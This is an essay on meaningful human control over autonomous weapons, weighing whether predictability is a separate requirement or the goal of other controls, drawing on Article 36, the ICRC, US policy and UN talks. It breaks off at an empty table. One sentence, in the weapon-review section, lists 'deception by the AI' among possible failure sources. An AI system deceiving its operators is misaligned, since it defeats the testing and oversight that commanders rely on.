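# The elements of meaningful human control over autonomous systems, and the place of predictability among them

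## What meaningful human control means and where the idea came from

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough control over an autonomous system to answer for what it does. The idea comes from a dispute about weapons, and most of the writing on it still concerns them. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and wants a treaty on such weapons, describes how they work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors detect heat, shape, speed or some other signal, and the weapon strikes when the signal matches a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activated the weapon does not choose the particular object it hits,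 and probably will not know beforehand which object it will hit, or exactly when and where.

This definition doesn't require artificial intelligence. It covers landmines and the ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020) recounts that Sweden has objected to so wide a definition because it includes weapons that many states have used for decades without much complaint. The objection has some force if the aim is a ban, but the breadth helps in working out what control consists of, because armies already have habits and rules for handling these older weapons.

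### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a junior British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had been less definite in a doctrine note two years earlier. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. Letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, the ministry wrote, would be "only a small technical step", and legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36, a UK organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons, compared the two positions in *Killer Robots* (2013) and found the promise too weak. Humans would set at least part of the mission for any weapon people envisage, so even a highly autonomous weapon could count as being under "human control". The group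 asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It published the paper and a press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, on 23 April 2013, as it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

People who took up the phrase often dropped the words "over individual attacks". Within a year or so, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) pointed out in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that the shortened phrase could mean control over the weapon, its targeting functions or each attack. Article 36 considered the dropped words important because the law of war requires a human judgement about each attack. Article 36 (2016) feared that armies would otherwise broaden the meaning of "an attack" until one judgement at the start covered a whole operation.

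People used to discuss human control by asking whether a person was in, on or out of the "loop". A person is in the loop when the system cannot fire until they authorise the strike. Some border sentry guns, for example, pick out human targets by themselves but wait for permission to fire. A person is on the loop when the system fires by itself while they watch and can stop it, as with many air defence systems. With a landmine, everyone is out of the loop, because nobody approves the explosion or can prevent it.

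Article 36 thought this vocabulary failed to capture whether a person has meaningful control. Its memo to UN delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), gives the now standard counterexample of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but has almost no control. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes the problems with being on the loop. The supervisor needs a continuous grasp of the situation, time to act and a way to intervene, and even with all three, people tend to trust the machine too much. Air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off.

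### Why "meaningful" has no definition

Article 36 deliberately left the meaning of "meaningful" open. Its 2016 paper starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who just presses a button does not count as exercising control. There must therefore be a threshold somewhere above pressing a button. Article 36 used "meaningful" to indicate that this threshold exists without specifying where it lies, and called the result "a space for discussion and negotiation". The group had offered candidate requirements from the start, but as a way to structure the debate. When critics called the word vague, it replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" are just as vague until somebody spells out what kind of control they require.

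Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase "meaningful human control" with a "constructive ambiguity" that makes diplomatic dialogue easier, partly because negotiators can use it without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins. But Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warn in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that, without a definition, the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seems to resolve problems while only renaming them.

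In partial reply, UNIDIR pointed out that treaties already contain undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". But that term has a firmer standing than meaningful human control because it is part of a legal rule, which states must apply and can argue over case by case. When *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reviewed the subject, twelve years after the phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared, the concept had no place in existing humanitarian law and no generally accepted definition.

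The same openness made the idea easy to apply beyond weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) began with weapons and extended their account to self-driving cars. One of their opening cases is a 2016 crash in which a driver died because the car's system misclassified a large white truck as part of the sky. Liu and Xu also apply the idea to medical diagnosis and judicial assistance, and treat it as a principle for AI in general.

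*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing control with command in military robotics, arguing that it seems paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then limit them to satisfy a control requirement. This drawback is real, since many of the proposed elements of control restrict what the system may do.

### What the control is supposed to secure

One worry behind the phrase is the responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, takes the purpose of such control to be avoiding these gaps. Horowitz and Scharre describe how one might arise when a weapon that complies with the law when it works properly malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. People designed, tested and deployed the weapon, but the person in charge did not choose that target, and it is possible that nobody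 is held responsible for the error. Simply assigning the blame to someone would not help much. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blaming someone who lacked them would be unfair, and courts would struggle to convict. Avoiding the gap therefore requires giving someone real control before any harm occurs.

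The other worry concerns humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties come up constantly.

- Distinction: those who attack must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality: the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect.
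- Precaution: they must take care to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target, choosing suitable means and calling the attack off when circumstances require it.

These duties bind people. A machine runs a process rather than applying the law, as Article 36 puts it, and a commander anticipates the results of that process when judging whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC concludes that, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not pick the target, the user must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for changes that a person could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

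People disagree about how much existing law settles. Horowitz and Scharre write that some see meaningful human control as only a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with existing law, while others see it as an additional requirement that a weapon could fail even if its use satisfied every other rule. Predictability enters the discussion because, on either view, someone has to anticipate what the weapon will do.

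### Predictability and reliability

The ICRC defines predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, including the effects that will result. This broad sense includes outcomes, while a narrow sense covers only the process by which the system carries out its task. Reliability is how consistently the system works as intended, without failures or unintended effects.

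An anti-personnel landmine can be very reliable, going off every time something above a certain weight presses on it. That also makes it very predictable in the narrow sense, because anyone can state the rule it follows. But the soldier who lays it doesn't know whether an enemy, a farmer or a child will step on it, or in which year, so in the broad sense it is extremely unpredictable. This unpredictability led to the indiscriminate effects for which states banned such mines in 1997.

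Now suppose a third of the mines never go off because their fuzes are poor, but the army has laid them in a fenced and guarded strip that only an attacking soldier would enter. Whoever laid them can still predict fairly well what they will do and to whom. The ICRC also allows that a system can be predictable in its general functioning and likely effects even if it breaks down frequently.

The fence accounts for most of the difference in predictability between the two minefields. The ICRC insists that predictability and reliability depend on the machine and also on its task, its environment and how it interacts with that environment. A weapon that behaves predictably in one place may stop doing so in another, even if its software has not changed.

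### A shell that finds its own target

A less extreme weapon than the mine makes a better test case. BONUS is an artillery shell for attacking armoured vehicles, and the figures here come from its maker's *155mm BONUS* (BAE Systems, 2017). A gun crew fires the shell at an area up to 35 kilometres away. Over that area, it releases two sensor-fuzed submunitions, smaller charges that each carry their own sensors. They fall at 45 metres a second and spin fifteen times a second, so the sensors sweep the ground in a spiral. The search area is a circle about 200 metres across, at most 32,000 square metres, or four to five football pitches. Infrared sensors detect heat while a laser sensor measures the profile of whatever lies below. If the readings match a stored target profile, the submunition fires a metal slug into the object. If it finds no match, it destroys itself.

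Once the gun fires, the crew cannot recall or redirect the submunitions, so everyone is "out of the loop". All human control comes before launch. According to Musco Eklund, it consists of choosing where the target area lies and limiting its size, programming the profile, observing the weather and calculating the trajectory. A rule requiring the power to intervene at all times would therefore put this weapon outside meaningful human control, although states use it without much controversy. Sweden argues that people can exercise meaningful control before launch.

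Article 36 examined the same kind of weapon in 2013 and was more cautious. A submunition that detects targets by their heat might strike a tractor, a lorry or a school bus, because their engines are warm too. The laser profile sensor on BONUS helps reject false targets, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. But the group also explained why such a weapon might be acceptable. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander should be able to know what else is in the area and weigh the risk to civilians before ordering the shot.

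The shell is predictable in the narrow sense and, within bounds, in the broad sense. The commander can predict that the submunitions will hit either something in the circle that matches the profile or nothing, but not which of three tanks they will hit. The three legal duties rest on that forecast. Distinction depends on what in the circle could match the profile, proportionality on who is near it, and precaution on how recently someone observed the circle. If a bus with a similar enough profile drives in after the last observation, the forecast fails even though the shell works as designed.

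### Part, means or end

The commander of that battery had fixed the area, the profile and the timing. The commander may have had control because the outcome was predictable, or the outcome may have been predictable because the commander had control. UNIDIR said something close to both. It said that a weapon has to behave predictably to be under control, and that its predictability largely results from its function and from the space and time in which people use it. The institute listed function, space and time as separate ways of shaping control.

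An item on a list of elements can be part of control, a means to it, or the end it serves. In driving, being able to turn the wheel is part of controlling the car. A clean windscreen is a means to control, and a good set of cameras might replace it. Keeping the car on the road is the end that control serves. Lists seldom specify which relation applies, and for predictability this makes a practical difference, for example if an engineer replaces the shell's stored profile with an image classifier whose mistakes nobody can foresee.

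If predictability is part of control, the new shell is not under meaningful human control, no matter how well informed the crew is or how clear the chain of command. A treaty would then need to test for predictability separately and define how much is enough.

If predictability is a means to control, the crew may be able to make up for losing it with something else, such as a radio link through which an observer can abort the strike. Predictability would then matter only as much as it contributed to control in each case, which might sometimes be very little.

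If predictability is the goal, the small area, the recent observation and the crew's knowledge of the weapon matter because they make the outcome foreseeable. Listing predictability beside them would count the same thing twice. Predictability would instead be the standard for judging whether the crew had done enough of the rest, and the one thing they could not give up. They could drop any other element if they could predict the outcome just as well without it, unless that element also served another purpose.

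The main accounts treat predictability in roughly three ways. Article 36 and the ICRC count it among the requirements for meaningful human control. Musco Eklund suggests that it may be a "goal-element" which the other elements try to achieve, and Kwik, in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), also makes it a goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not list it and build their account from two other conditions.

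## The view that predictability is a requirement in its own right

### Article 36's list

Article 36's fullest list of elements dates from April 2016, when states met in Geneva to hear experts on autonomous weapons. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, asked what improves human control over technology of any kind, and then applied the answer to weapons. Heather Roff was a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, and Richard Moyes was Article 36's managing partner. They offered the list as a working tool and did not claim that it was complete. It has four elements:

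- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. Predictable technology functions as people expect "within certain understood parameters". Reliability includes failing safely: every tool breaks eventually, so designers should make sure that a fault doesn't turn into a catastrophe. If the technology is transparent, an operator can query it about its goals and the reasoning behind its actions, through an interface that suits people in the field.
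- The user has accurate information. They know which outcomes they want and which they must avoid, how the technology works, and what else is in the place where it will operate.
- People act in time and can intervene in time. Someone starts the system while the information they are acting on is still relevant, and there is some way to step in afterwards. "In time" may mean picoseconds or days, and Roff and Moyes allow another system to do the intervening.
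- People are accountable to a certain standard. They know beforehand that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do. This applies to the organisations that produce the system as well as to the person who uses it.

*Key elements of meaningful human control*, a shorter briefing that Article 36 issued for the same meeting, has almost the same list, but with "timely human judgement and action" in place of the longer paper's "timely human action". Requiring judgement rules out the button-presser from the group's 2013 memo, who acts in time without judging anything.

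Predictability is part of the only element that describes the machine itself. The others mostly concern what people know, what they do and what happens to them afterwards. Roff and Moyes explain that predictability and reliability are the main measures by which people can tell whether something they built still functions as intended. A well-informed crew and a strict chain of command can't make a weapon predictable or reliable if it isn't. But Roff and Moyes don't think good technology is enough, because control also depends on understanding the goal and the surroundings.

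On the list, "predictable" describes the technology, but when Roff and Moyes discuss attacks, they write about a commander's ability to predict outcomes. They say this ability falls when the weapon is less predictable, reliable or transparent, when the environment is more complex, and when the attack covers a wider area or a longer period. The machine's predictability (roughly the narrow sense of the word) is therefore one of several things that affect how well a commander can foresee the results of an attack (the broad sense). Article 36 asks for a predictable machine and expects the commander to combine that predictability with knowledge of the surroundings. Roff and Moyes therefore conclude that designers must supply guidance and limits on where armies may use a weapon.

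### The ICRC's list

The ICRC arrived at a similar list through ethics. After a two-day meeting with independent experts in August 2017, it concluded in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that control must preserve a direct and close enough connection between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack. To that end, it proposed constraints concerning supervision, the technology and the circumstances of use.

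A supervisor can watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off. The surroundings may change at any moment after launch, so the ICRC sees a strong argument for constant supervision, which many defences against rockets and mortars already have. But it recognises that a communication link isn't feasible everywhere, for example under water, and that even with one the supervisor may react too slowly to prevent the first mistake.

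The technical requirements are predictability and reliability, including in the algorithms that the weapon runs.

The limits on use cover the task, the type of target, the environment, how long the weapon operates and how far it moves. A weapon that flies for ten minutes has less time to encounter something unexpected than one that loiters for two days, and the deep sea contains fewer civilians and less clutter than a coastal town. Some people would allow more autonomy for defensive tasks, though others answer that an army can later use the same weapon to attack. The ICRC thought the type of target was perhaps the most important factor, because ethical concerns are most acute when a machine targets people. Those concerns would remain even if the weapon attacked combatants very predictably.

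The ICRC doesn't list accountability as a constraint, since it treats responsibility as something that control protects. Article 36 wants the user to have information about the surroundings, while the ICRC would restrict them directly. Although the ICRC recognizes that limits on area and time reduce uncertainty, it lists predictability separately, as a technical requirement. Shrinking the target area makes an attack easier to foresee without improving the weapon itself.

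### Unpredictability that designers build in

The case for a separate requirement depends on where unpredictability comes from. A commander can do a lot to reduce unpredictability that comes from the environment, for example by choosing an emptier area or firing sooner after the last observation. But the weapon's design is already finished when the commander receives it. If engineers have built a weapon whose responses nobody can foresee, using it carefully won't change those responses.

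Machine learning makes this problem much harder. To build a system that recognises tanks, engineers let an algorithm adjust itself on examples until its answers are good enough, rather than writing out the rule themselves. They know the system's inputs and outputs, but often not how it gets from one to the other. They can test it, but verification gets harder as the inputs become more complex and the system has more actions to choose from. Some systems stop learning before deployment, but others keep learning while they carry out their task, and these are the ICRC's main example of built-in unpredictability.

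Suppose an army tests a loitering drone in March and finds that it mistakes one civilian lorry in a thousand for a rocket launcher. In June a unit launches the drone, which keeps adjusting its recognition software in flight using data from its sensors. Two hours later it is running software that nobody has tested. It may have become better at distinguishing lorries from launchers, or much worse, and the commander can't tell which from the March figure. Any legal advice that relied on that figure is also out of date.

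The ICRC concludes that if a system continues to learn after testing, the checks on whether it will work as intended "are no longer meaningful", and that if armies used such a system for targeting, the link between human intent and outcome "would effectively be severed". States must carry out a legal review before they use a new weapon, and the ICRC finds it hard to see how reviewers could ever approve one that changes its own functioning, because what they had verified would not be valid later.

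To assess risk, a commander must estimate how likely a bad outcome is and how severe it would be. The ICRC points out that the likelihood may be impossible to estimate for an inherently unpredictable weapon. Neither better information about the target area nor the prospect of a court martial makes that estimate possible. Timely intervention could help, but only if there is a communications link and a person can react fast enough. Otherwise only the designers can address the problem, and a separate requirement of predictability makes it their duty to do so.

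This argument is sound but incomplete, because a commander who can't estimate the likelihood can still limit the severity. If the drone has fuel for twenty minutes and patrols open sea with only enemy warships in range, even a drastic change in its software can't do much harm to civilians, although its behavior remains unpredictable.

Containment works only if the weapon can't alter the limits. A fuel tank sets a hard limit, but a software boundary is reliable only if the designers ensure that the learning process can't change it. So even the drone over the open sea needs some predictable features. This supports making predictability a separate requirement, but a narrower one than the ICRC's, because it applies to the limits and not to everything the weapon does within them.

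The argument is weaker for systems that stop learning before deployment. The army deploys the same system it tested, so the test results still apply. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, raises the concern that the tests may have missed something. A system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce disastrous answers. For example, a classifier that had learned to recognise tanks by the churned mud around them would do well on a muddy test range but then fire at tractors in muddy fields. A commander who keeps to the tested conditions avoids some of this danger, provided that the testers recorded the conditions that turned out to matter.

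Boothby accepts that a fair assessment compares the machine with a fallible human. He still treats their errors differently because investigators can usually identify and understand a person's error, so that others learn from it. With an AI system, they may not find out what went wrong in time, or at all. This is a good reason to want systems that people can explain, but a weaker reason to want predictable ones, since a system's error rate could be well measured even if nobody could explain any individual error.

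### A means that may have no substitute

Article 36 and the ICRC give much the same reason for wanting predictability. Roff and Moyes, writing for Article 36, describe technology as a tool for translating a user's intent into outcomes. The ICRC calls predictability and reliability "means of connecting human agency and intent" with what the machine eventually does. Taken literally, this wording makes predictability a means to control, which seems odd for something on a list of requirements.

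A means can still deserve its own test. Brakes matter only because they stop the car, but vehicle inspectors test them separately because careful driving doesn't make up for brakes that fail. Whether predictability should be treated the same way depends on whether anything else can connect intent to outcome without it.

An operator's intent can sometimes reach the outcome without a forecast. If a drone proposes targets and waits for an operator to approve each one, every strike matches the operator's intent at the moment of approval, even though the operator can't foresee which vehicles the drone will propose. But this drone isn't an autonomous weapon, since it doesn't attack without further human action. If the operator only has a veto, the weapon is autonomous and its strikes are less closely tied to the operator's intent, because a strike goes ahead whenever the operator is distracted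 or too slow. If the operator has no link to the weapon at all, as with an artillery shell after firing, the operator's intent can reach the outcome only through a forecast.

So predictability is a means on this account, and its importance depends on what other means are available. Nothing can substitute for it when a weapon is out of contact, which justifies a separate requirement for such weapons even if predictability has no value of its own. This argument doesn't justify demanding as much predictability from a weapon under close supervision. It also leaves open whether the forecast has to come from a predictable machine, since a small and well-observed area might do as well. Musco Eklund takes up that possibility in suggesting that the other elements serve predictability.

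### The ICRC's proposed ban and the Pentagon's directive

In May 2021 the ICRC turned this item on its list into a proposed prohibition. Its position paper recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limits on the rest. These would cover the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, the presence of civilians, and human supervision.

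The limits apply to weapons that neither ban covers, so an army couldn't exempt an unpredictable weapon from prohibition just by promising to supervise it closely. The ban on unpredictable weapons concerns their effects, and it covers how people use a weapon as well as its design. A simple, well-understood weapon could therefore fall under it if an army left it active for weeks in a busy town. A state might argue that the ban doesn't cover a weapon with obscure software if its effects in a narrow, specified use are clear enough. The ICRC's requirement that people can also understand and explain the effects makes that argument harder to defend.

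The US Defense Department has had rules since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and doesn't use the standard of meaningful human control. It addresses predictability through testing, in which developers must show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator.

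The directive also requires a system to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, to show that it still works as intended and has kept its safety features. This doesn't ban drones that learn in flight, but nobody could retest one between adjustments. An army that followed the rule would have to switch off the learning during missions or confine it to functions that don't affect what the weapon does.

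On this point, American policy is closer to the ICRC's view than their diplomatic dispute suggests. Both treat a weapon's behaviour as something to establish before deployment, separately from the commander's care in using it. They differ mainly in who can hold the state to that standard. The US Defense Department runs the tests and can change its own directive, while the ICRC wants an international rule that binds states even if their defence ministries no longer want to follow it.

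### The draft text of the UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose parties decide by consensus and can add protocols on particular weapons. In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), without deciding whether it would be binding. From 2024 the Dutch chair developed a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

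The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December, does not contain the word "predictable". The closest provision prohibits using a lethal autonomous weapon system if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. To meet this standard, under another provision, States should ensure that those responsible for the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that it can make by itself. Other provisions cover testing, training and a means of deactivating the weapon.

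This version treats predictability as an outcome. It requires foreseeable effects and lists limits on use as one way to achieve them, but it doesn't separately require the machine to behave predictably.

By July 2026 that had changed. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on the draft report that delegates took into their final session. The draft kept the prohibition on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. It also had a paragraph on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". This requirement applied to the machine's functions across its life cycle, in addition to its effects in a particular attack.

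The ICRC urged states to keep both provisions and read them together, as a way of applying the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, but it still thought the draft too weak. Among other things, it wanted to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their status is easier to foresee. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers, but may be purely civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is far less likely to change status in the meantime, so a judgement that it is a lawful target stays valid for longer. Limiting targets can therefore provide some predictability without any change to the software.

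The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari called this a significant diplomatic breakthrough but doubted that the definition of the weapons had settled the key questions. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations but thought it failed to reflect all the progress delegates had made. According to Automated Decision Research, 76 states had by then backed negotiations based on the group's text. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

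Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that, despite majority support, the convention's review conference failed on 21 November 2026 to agree a mandate for negotiating a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The ICRC regretted the outcome, while the Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward". So far, a separate predictability requirement has appeared in a UN draft, but no treaty obliges states to follow it.

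Russia's position raises the question of what such a requirement would add if the law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit. Article 36's worry that armies will stretch the term "attack" suggests an answer. Roff and Moyes point out that nobody has defined in practical terms how large an area or how long a period a single attack may cover, so a commander could claim to have followed the existing rule while knowing too little to predict the outcome. A requirement that applies to the weapon's own functions is harder to evade in this way because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines an attack. Armies could still stretch the term when using weapons that meet the requirement.

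### Whether one element can make up for another

In the earlier example, an engineer has replaced an artillery shell's stored profile with an unpredictable classifier. An observer has just confirmed that the shell's search area contains three tanks and nothing else.

Under the December 2025 wording, the attack could well be lawful. The munition will hit either a tank or the ground, so the commander can anticipate and limit its effects. Good observation and a small area make up for the poor classifier. Under the July 2026 wording, the state must also ensure that the munition identifies targets in an adequately predictable way. If it doesn't, the munition fails this requirement even though this particular shot endangers no civilians.

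That is a real drawback of a separate test, which can exclude weapons that people could have used safely. The test helps when another unit, in a hurry, fires the same munition into an area last observed an hour earlier. A rule about results relies on every commander setting the right limits every time, while a rule about the machine can stop the weapon before any commander receives it. The value of this safeguard depends on how well armies keep to limits under pressure, and a rule for wartime shouldn't assume that they always will.

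Roff and Moyes ask for "sufficient" predictability, reliability, transparency, confidence in the information, clarity of human action, potential for intervention, and accountability, which together constitute meaningful human control. The natural reading is that a weapon must reach a minimum on each, so that excellent accountability doesn't compensate for a weapon that nobody can predict. But they don't specify the minimums and admit that doing so may be difficult. If less predictability is sufficient whenever the area is empty or the supervision is close, the other elements can compensate for its absence, and the separate test for predictability loses most of its effect. The word "adequately" in the UN draft can be read the same way.

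The required level of predictability could depend on the use without being left entirely to the commander. Boothby expects states to treat the trustworthiness of AI as a matter of degree. They would set thresholds for different uses in national policy, and testers would measure each system against the threshold for its intended use. He suggests that, on a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and most uses of force would require a high or very high score. A supply drone could presumably pass with a lower score. Trustworthiness is broader than predictability, but the same method would work for both. One element of human control could then partly make up for another, but officials would decide by how much before the fighting started. However, there is no agreed way yet to measure the score.

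A separate test would also close what looks like a gap in the December text. One provision requires that the system be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This would stop a drone from extending its own search area or adding a new type of target. But suppose the drone keeps to its instructions (tanks only, inside this square, for one hour) while it relearns in flight what a tank looks like. On a narrow reading, the parameters haven't changed, although the drone may now hit different objects. The text doesn't define mission parameters, so a state could argue for a broader reading. A requirement that the identification function itself be predictable would cover the case under either reading.

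### What a weapon review must show

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Boothby explains that states usually base this review on the weapon's intended use. Reviewers don't have to consider uses that nobody intends, but if the intended use changes, the state needs new legal advice. A commander may then assume that the weapon is lawful within any constraints the review has set.

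If predictability is only a result, not a requirement in its own right, reviewers need to find at least one realistic use in which a commander can foresee and limit the weapon's effects. They can approve a weapon with a classifier that is hard to understand for use against naval targets far from shipping lanes, for example, and write that condition into the instructions. Most of their evidence is about how well the weapon suits its surroundings. The commander still makes the final judgement and has to confirm on the day that the conditions hold.

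If predictability is a separate test, reviewers also need evidence about how the machine functions. Testers would have to reproduce the kinds, sources and quantities of data the system will meet and the tasks people will give it. Boothby would have them check whether the system reliably warns its operator when it isn't working as designed. He also wants a complete list of what could make it go wrong, including bias, a misunderstood task, hacking, corrupted software and deception by the AI. That list may be impossible to complete for the systems that cause the most concern, since one reason to call a system unpredictable is that nobody can list everything that could make it go wrong. A strict reviewer would then have to reject such a system, even if it had done well in the tests.

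The difference is clearest for a weapon that changes its own functioning. If predictability is a separate test, the ICRC's objection is decisive, because the evidence would no longer be valid once the weapon began to learn. A state could still argue under a rule about results that fixed limits on fuel, area and targets make the effects foreseeable whatever the weapon learns. The December text calls for a new review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. If this included changes the weapon makes to itself, each significant change would need its own review, which would make learning during a mission impracticable. But the provision refers to developing or modifying existing weapons, which may cover only changes made by engineers.

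Networks of sensors and weapons also make review harder. The definition that the expert group adopted covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Sari points out that in a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. It may therefore be impossible to say in advance which components make up the weapon. Boothby adds that several linked AI systems may form a whole that nobody can explain, and asks whether that would make it legally unacceptable. A reviewer needs a fixed set of components to test before certifying the functions of such a weapon. If the state can't provide one, it could limit the network to combinations that it has tested, but the network would then lose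 some of the flexibility for which armies build it. Otherwise the commander has to predict what the network will do, and may know which sensors are working that day but can't test how they behave together.

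## The view that predictability is the goal the other elements serve

Article 36 and the ICRC list predictability alongside understanding, limits on use and supervision. But when they explain why a small target area or a well-informed commander matters, they usually say, in part, that it makes the attack easier to foresee. Musco Eklund noticed this pattern while comparing a wider range of lists, and suggested that predictability might be a different kind of element from the rest.

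### Seven elements and a tentative remark

She wrote the report as a law student, for a master's project at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which published it in February 2020. She chose nine actors to cover the three main positions on autonomous weapons: that existing law is enough, that some regulation would help, and that states should ban the weapons. Four were civil society organisations: the ICRC, Article 36, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers. The others were the United States, Russia, Sweden, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries.

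She read what the states and organisations had published up to November 2019, mostly for the UN talks, and picked out everything about how people should control autonomy in weapons. She treated these passages as each actor's definition of meaningful human control, then looked for recurring themes. The organisations wrote in more detail than the states, but she valued the states' views more highly as a source because states make international law.

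She found seven elements. The first is context control, or limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, area, time or surroundings. The others are understanding the weapon, understanding the environment, predictability and reliability, human supervision with the ability to intervene, accountability, and ethical considerations including human dignity.

A table in the report compares four of the more detailed definitions, those of the ICRC, iPRAW, Article 36 and the United States. All four have an entry for predictability and reliability, while only two have one for context control, for accountability or for ethics. (An empty box, she warns, doesn't mean that the actor never addressed the subject elsewhere.)

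The four agree less than the full row suggests. The ICRC's entry concerns the consequences of use, while those of Article 36 and the United States concern how the weapon itself functions. For iPRAW, predictability and reliability determine how much human control is necessary. Predictability is therefore a fact about the weapon that people have to know before they can decide how closely to control it, rather than a part of control or a result of it.

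In her comments on this row, Musco Eklund writes that predictability "could even be considered" an overarching "goal-element" that the other elements are meant to achieve. She gives three examples: context control increases predictability, understanding the weapon makes its use more predictable, and understanding the environment makes the weapon's interaction with it more predictable. The crew of the BONUS shell relied on all three before firing.

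Her examples cover only three of the other six elements. She doesn't explain how supervision, accountability or human dignity would serve predictability, and it is hard to see how dignity could. She also reports in the same passage that some actors connect predictability with the design of the weapon, which the examples don't cover.

She didn't develop the idea further. She concluded that meaningful human control was still too poorly defined to base regulation on, partly because words such as "predictability" and "understanding" have no fixed meaning until someone applies them to a particular case.

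### Kwik's facets and processes

Jonathan Kwik, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, took up the remark in May 2022 and built a model that incorporates it. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik blames the vagueness of the concept on people who propose elements as separate criteria, without relating them to one another or to the way armies make decisions. Kwik hypothesises that the rival accounts form a consistent picture when described abstractly enough, and that each element depends on others that come earlier in time.

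Kwik collected statements, reports and academic work from 2013 to 2021. A text qualified if it claimed, directly or by implication, that some condition would contribute to meaningful human control, or was necessary for it, a precondition for it or a key element of it. Texts that argued for only one condition qualified too. Kwik gave all statements equal weight, so a single academic's view counted as much as a government's.

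Kwik used Musco Eklund's seven categories as a starting point for sorting this material. Kwik left out the seventh, ethics, as a reason for wanting control rather than an expression of it, and merged and divided the other six into five "facets". A facet is a requirement that a decision-maker must implement to attain meaningful human control. Kwik also identified "processes", the links between facets, by searching the texts for phrases such as "is a function of", "would require" and "is linked to", which suggest that one facet affects another.

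The decision-maker is the "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon, usually a commander. Kwik arranges the facets in the order a deployer meets them in the military targeting cycle, the routine armies use to choose targets, match weapons to them and review the results.

| Step | Facet | What the deployer does or has |
|---|---|---|
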